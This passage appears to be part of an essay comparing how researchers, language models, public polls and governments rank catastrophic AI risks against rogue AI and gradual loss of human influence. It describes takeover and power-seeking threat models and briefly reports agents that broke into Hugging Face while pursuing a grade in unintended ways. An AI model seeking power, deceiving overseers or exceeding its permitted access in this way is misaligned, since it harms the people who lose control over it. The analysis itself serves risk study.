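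Every machine in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks. The scenario therefore closely resembles one by Kaczynski that had troubled Bill Joy in 2000, in which people hand over decisions to machines because the results are better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this scenario as a separate route to disaster because no single agent or event causes it. In one version, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities.

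The obvious objection is that people would notice. Voters who were getting poorer could demand a share of the profits, perhaps through a tax on robots like the one Moravec proposed, and obedient machines would help to collect it. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid the outcome, but only with international coordination, regulation and a good deal of new research. Another weakness is the assumption of steady progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they generally combine uninterrupted technological advance with a slow decline in human influence. If progress stalled or governments responded to early job losses, the decline might stop halfway. US unemployment was still below 5% in 2026, so the labour market offered little evidence that the process had gone far.

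A rogue agent and a gradual loss of human influence call for different defences. A reliable off switch helps against a rogue agent, but not in a society that depends too heavily on AI to turn it off. Taxes and labour laws might slow a gradual loss of influence, but they wouldn't contain an escaped agent. If a ranking puts both dangers under "loss of control", readers can't tell which defence they need.

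### Four causes and six scenarios

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides catastrophic risks from AI into four groups by cause.

| Cause | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a disease, or somebody deliberately releases uncontrolled agents |
| AI race | Structural | Armies rush to automate weapons, or companies put profits before safety |
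| Organisational risks | Accidental | A laboratory with a poor safety culture leaks a dangerous system |
| Rogue AI | Internal | A system pursues a flawed goal to extremes, acquires new goals, seeks power or deceives its overseers |

Only the last group requires a machine to resist control. For malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system that designed harmless medicines and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours the system had done what they asked and generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare organisational risks to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, disasters in which nobody wanted harm and no machine had aims of its own.

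One event can have several of these causes. The break-in at Hugging Face counts as rogue AI because the agents pursued a grade in a way OpenAI had not intended, and as an organisational risk because OpenAI did not keep them isolated or notice what they were doing. If competition had led OpenAI to rush its testing, the AI race would be a third cause. Anyone ranking the four causes separately would have to choose where to count such an event, and that choice could raise or lower rogue AI's position.

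Specialists have not agreed on which route is the most dangerous. In August 2020 a survey went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The results appeared in 2021. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

- a single hostile superintelligence quickly takes over the world
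- several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, become powerful enough to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human influence
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence
- AI makes a war between people worse
- somebody deliberately misuses AI
- something else happens

The medians for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and "something else" had the highest median, 20%. Medians need not add up to 100%. Individual opinions were stronger than the similar medians suggest. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

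No scenario led the others, partly because the survey split misaligned systems across the first three. The median respondent gave those three 50% between them, so as a single entry they would have been far ahead of war or misuse. The third may not count as rogue AI, though, because people could lose influence to such systems gradually, without any machine resisting them. Someone at that median who saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would therefore put the chance of one caused by rogue AI at 5% or less.

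Since entering the field, 69% of these specialists had lowered their probability estimate for the classic scenario of a single hostile superintelligence. Some may have done so only because they had come to expect another kind of catastrophe to happen first, so the lower estimates do not necessarily mean they had become less worried about a hostile superintelligence.

### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. He ran it five times at each reasoning setting, and also asked the models which of the four causes proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues was most likely (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

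| | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Rogue AI was the chosen cause in 88% of answers, the AI race in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. This is nearly the reverse of the Lancet commission's choice.

The agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because developers train language models on enormous collections of human writing, which very probably include the 2023 question, the published answers and many essays about rogue AI. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. He concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, altered by the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

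Such an average doesn't become more reliable when more models repeat it. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* models is only as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent ones, and with 0.9, to barely more than one. Newer models agreed with one another even more closely than older ones, as one would expect if they had learned from more of the same texts.

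Kauk found two patterns that copying doesn't fully explain. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the cheapest end and 13% at the most expensive. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the uncertainty ranges the models gave. Kauk leaves open whether capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but they might just be better at recalling the literature that warns about AI. He suggests checking whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

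The 88% is a share of first choices and, like the LessWrong votes, not a probability. A model that gave rogue AI a 40% chance of being the cause and each of the others 20% would choose rogue AI every time. The figure is therefore compatible with the 75 researchers' divided opinions.

Kauk is more concerned about the effect on readers. Someone who asks several chatbots about the danger will get much the same answer from each, and may mistake this for a consensus among people.

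### What the public fears

Polls of the public usually put AI well behind older dangers. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* reports that the share of Britons who chose "robots/artificial intelligence" as one of up to three likely causes of extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. In the United States, YouGov asked in 2023 how concerned people were about each of nine dangers, and AI came fifth. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) required people to name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years without seeing a list.

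| Poll | Method | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Chose up to three from a list | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| YouGov, United States, 2023 | Were at least somewhat concerned about each | 66% | 52% | 53% | Between 42% and 52% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Named three without a list | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |

In the British results, AI's share was only about half as large when people had to think of risks themselves instead of choosing from a list, while climate change gained 20 points and overtook nuclear war. Fewer people may have been worried about AI in 2024 than in 2023. It is more likely that many people choose AI when they see it on a list but don't think of it otherwise.

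Concern about AI was high by the autumn of 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. Neither result compares AI with nuclear war or climate change, and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about all three.

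Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing so. Misuse by people led rogue AI by 52% to 33%, even though the poll came out on 30 September, after a summer of news about rogue agents. People who say they fear "AI" therefore don't all fear the same event.

Concern also rose among American liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If people had been responding only to news about the technology, concern should have changed in both groups, so some of the change probably reflects what people think of the companies and politicians who promote AI.

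### What governments have put in writing

Official assessments don't clearly rank rogue AI either. The UK government keeps loss-of-control scenarios in a separate AI risk register, so its published grid doesn't show whether officials consider them more or less dangerous than a pandemic.

US President Donald Trump's public position on AI risk changed within weeks. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A month later he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

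This was a real change of tone, but it doesn't show how likely Trump thinks a rogue AI is. A president might set up such a task force to deal with foreign hackers, Chinese competition or escaped agents. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

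The clearest official reference to rogue AI came from China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party theory journal that officials read for guidance, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, the central fear about rogue AI, and that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

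The essay is evidence that the Party allows the danger to be discussed at a high level, and its description of the danger is more precise than the Forum's definition. But its subject is how countries should govern AI, and a government that wants more say over international rules has a reason to stress the risks. The essay contains a warning about survival but no judgement that rogue AI is more likely or deadlier than nuclear war.
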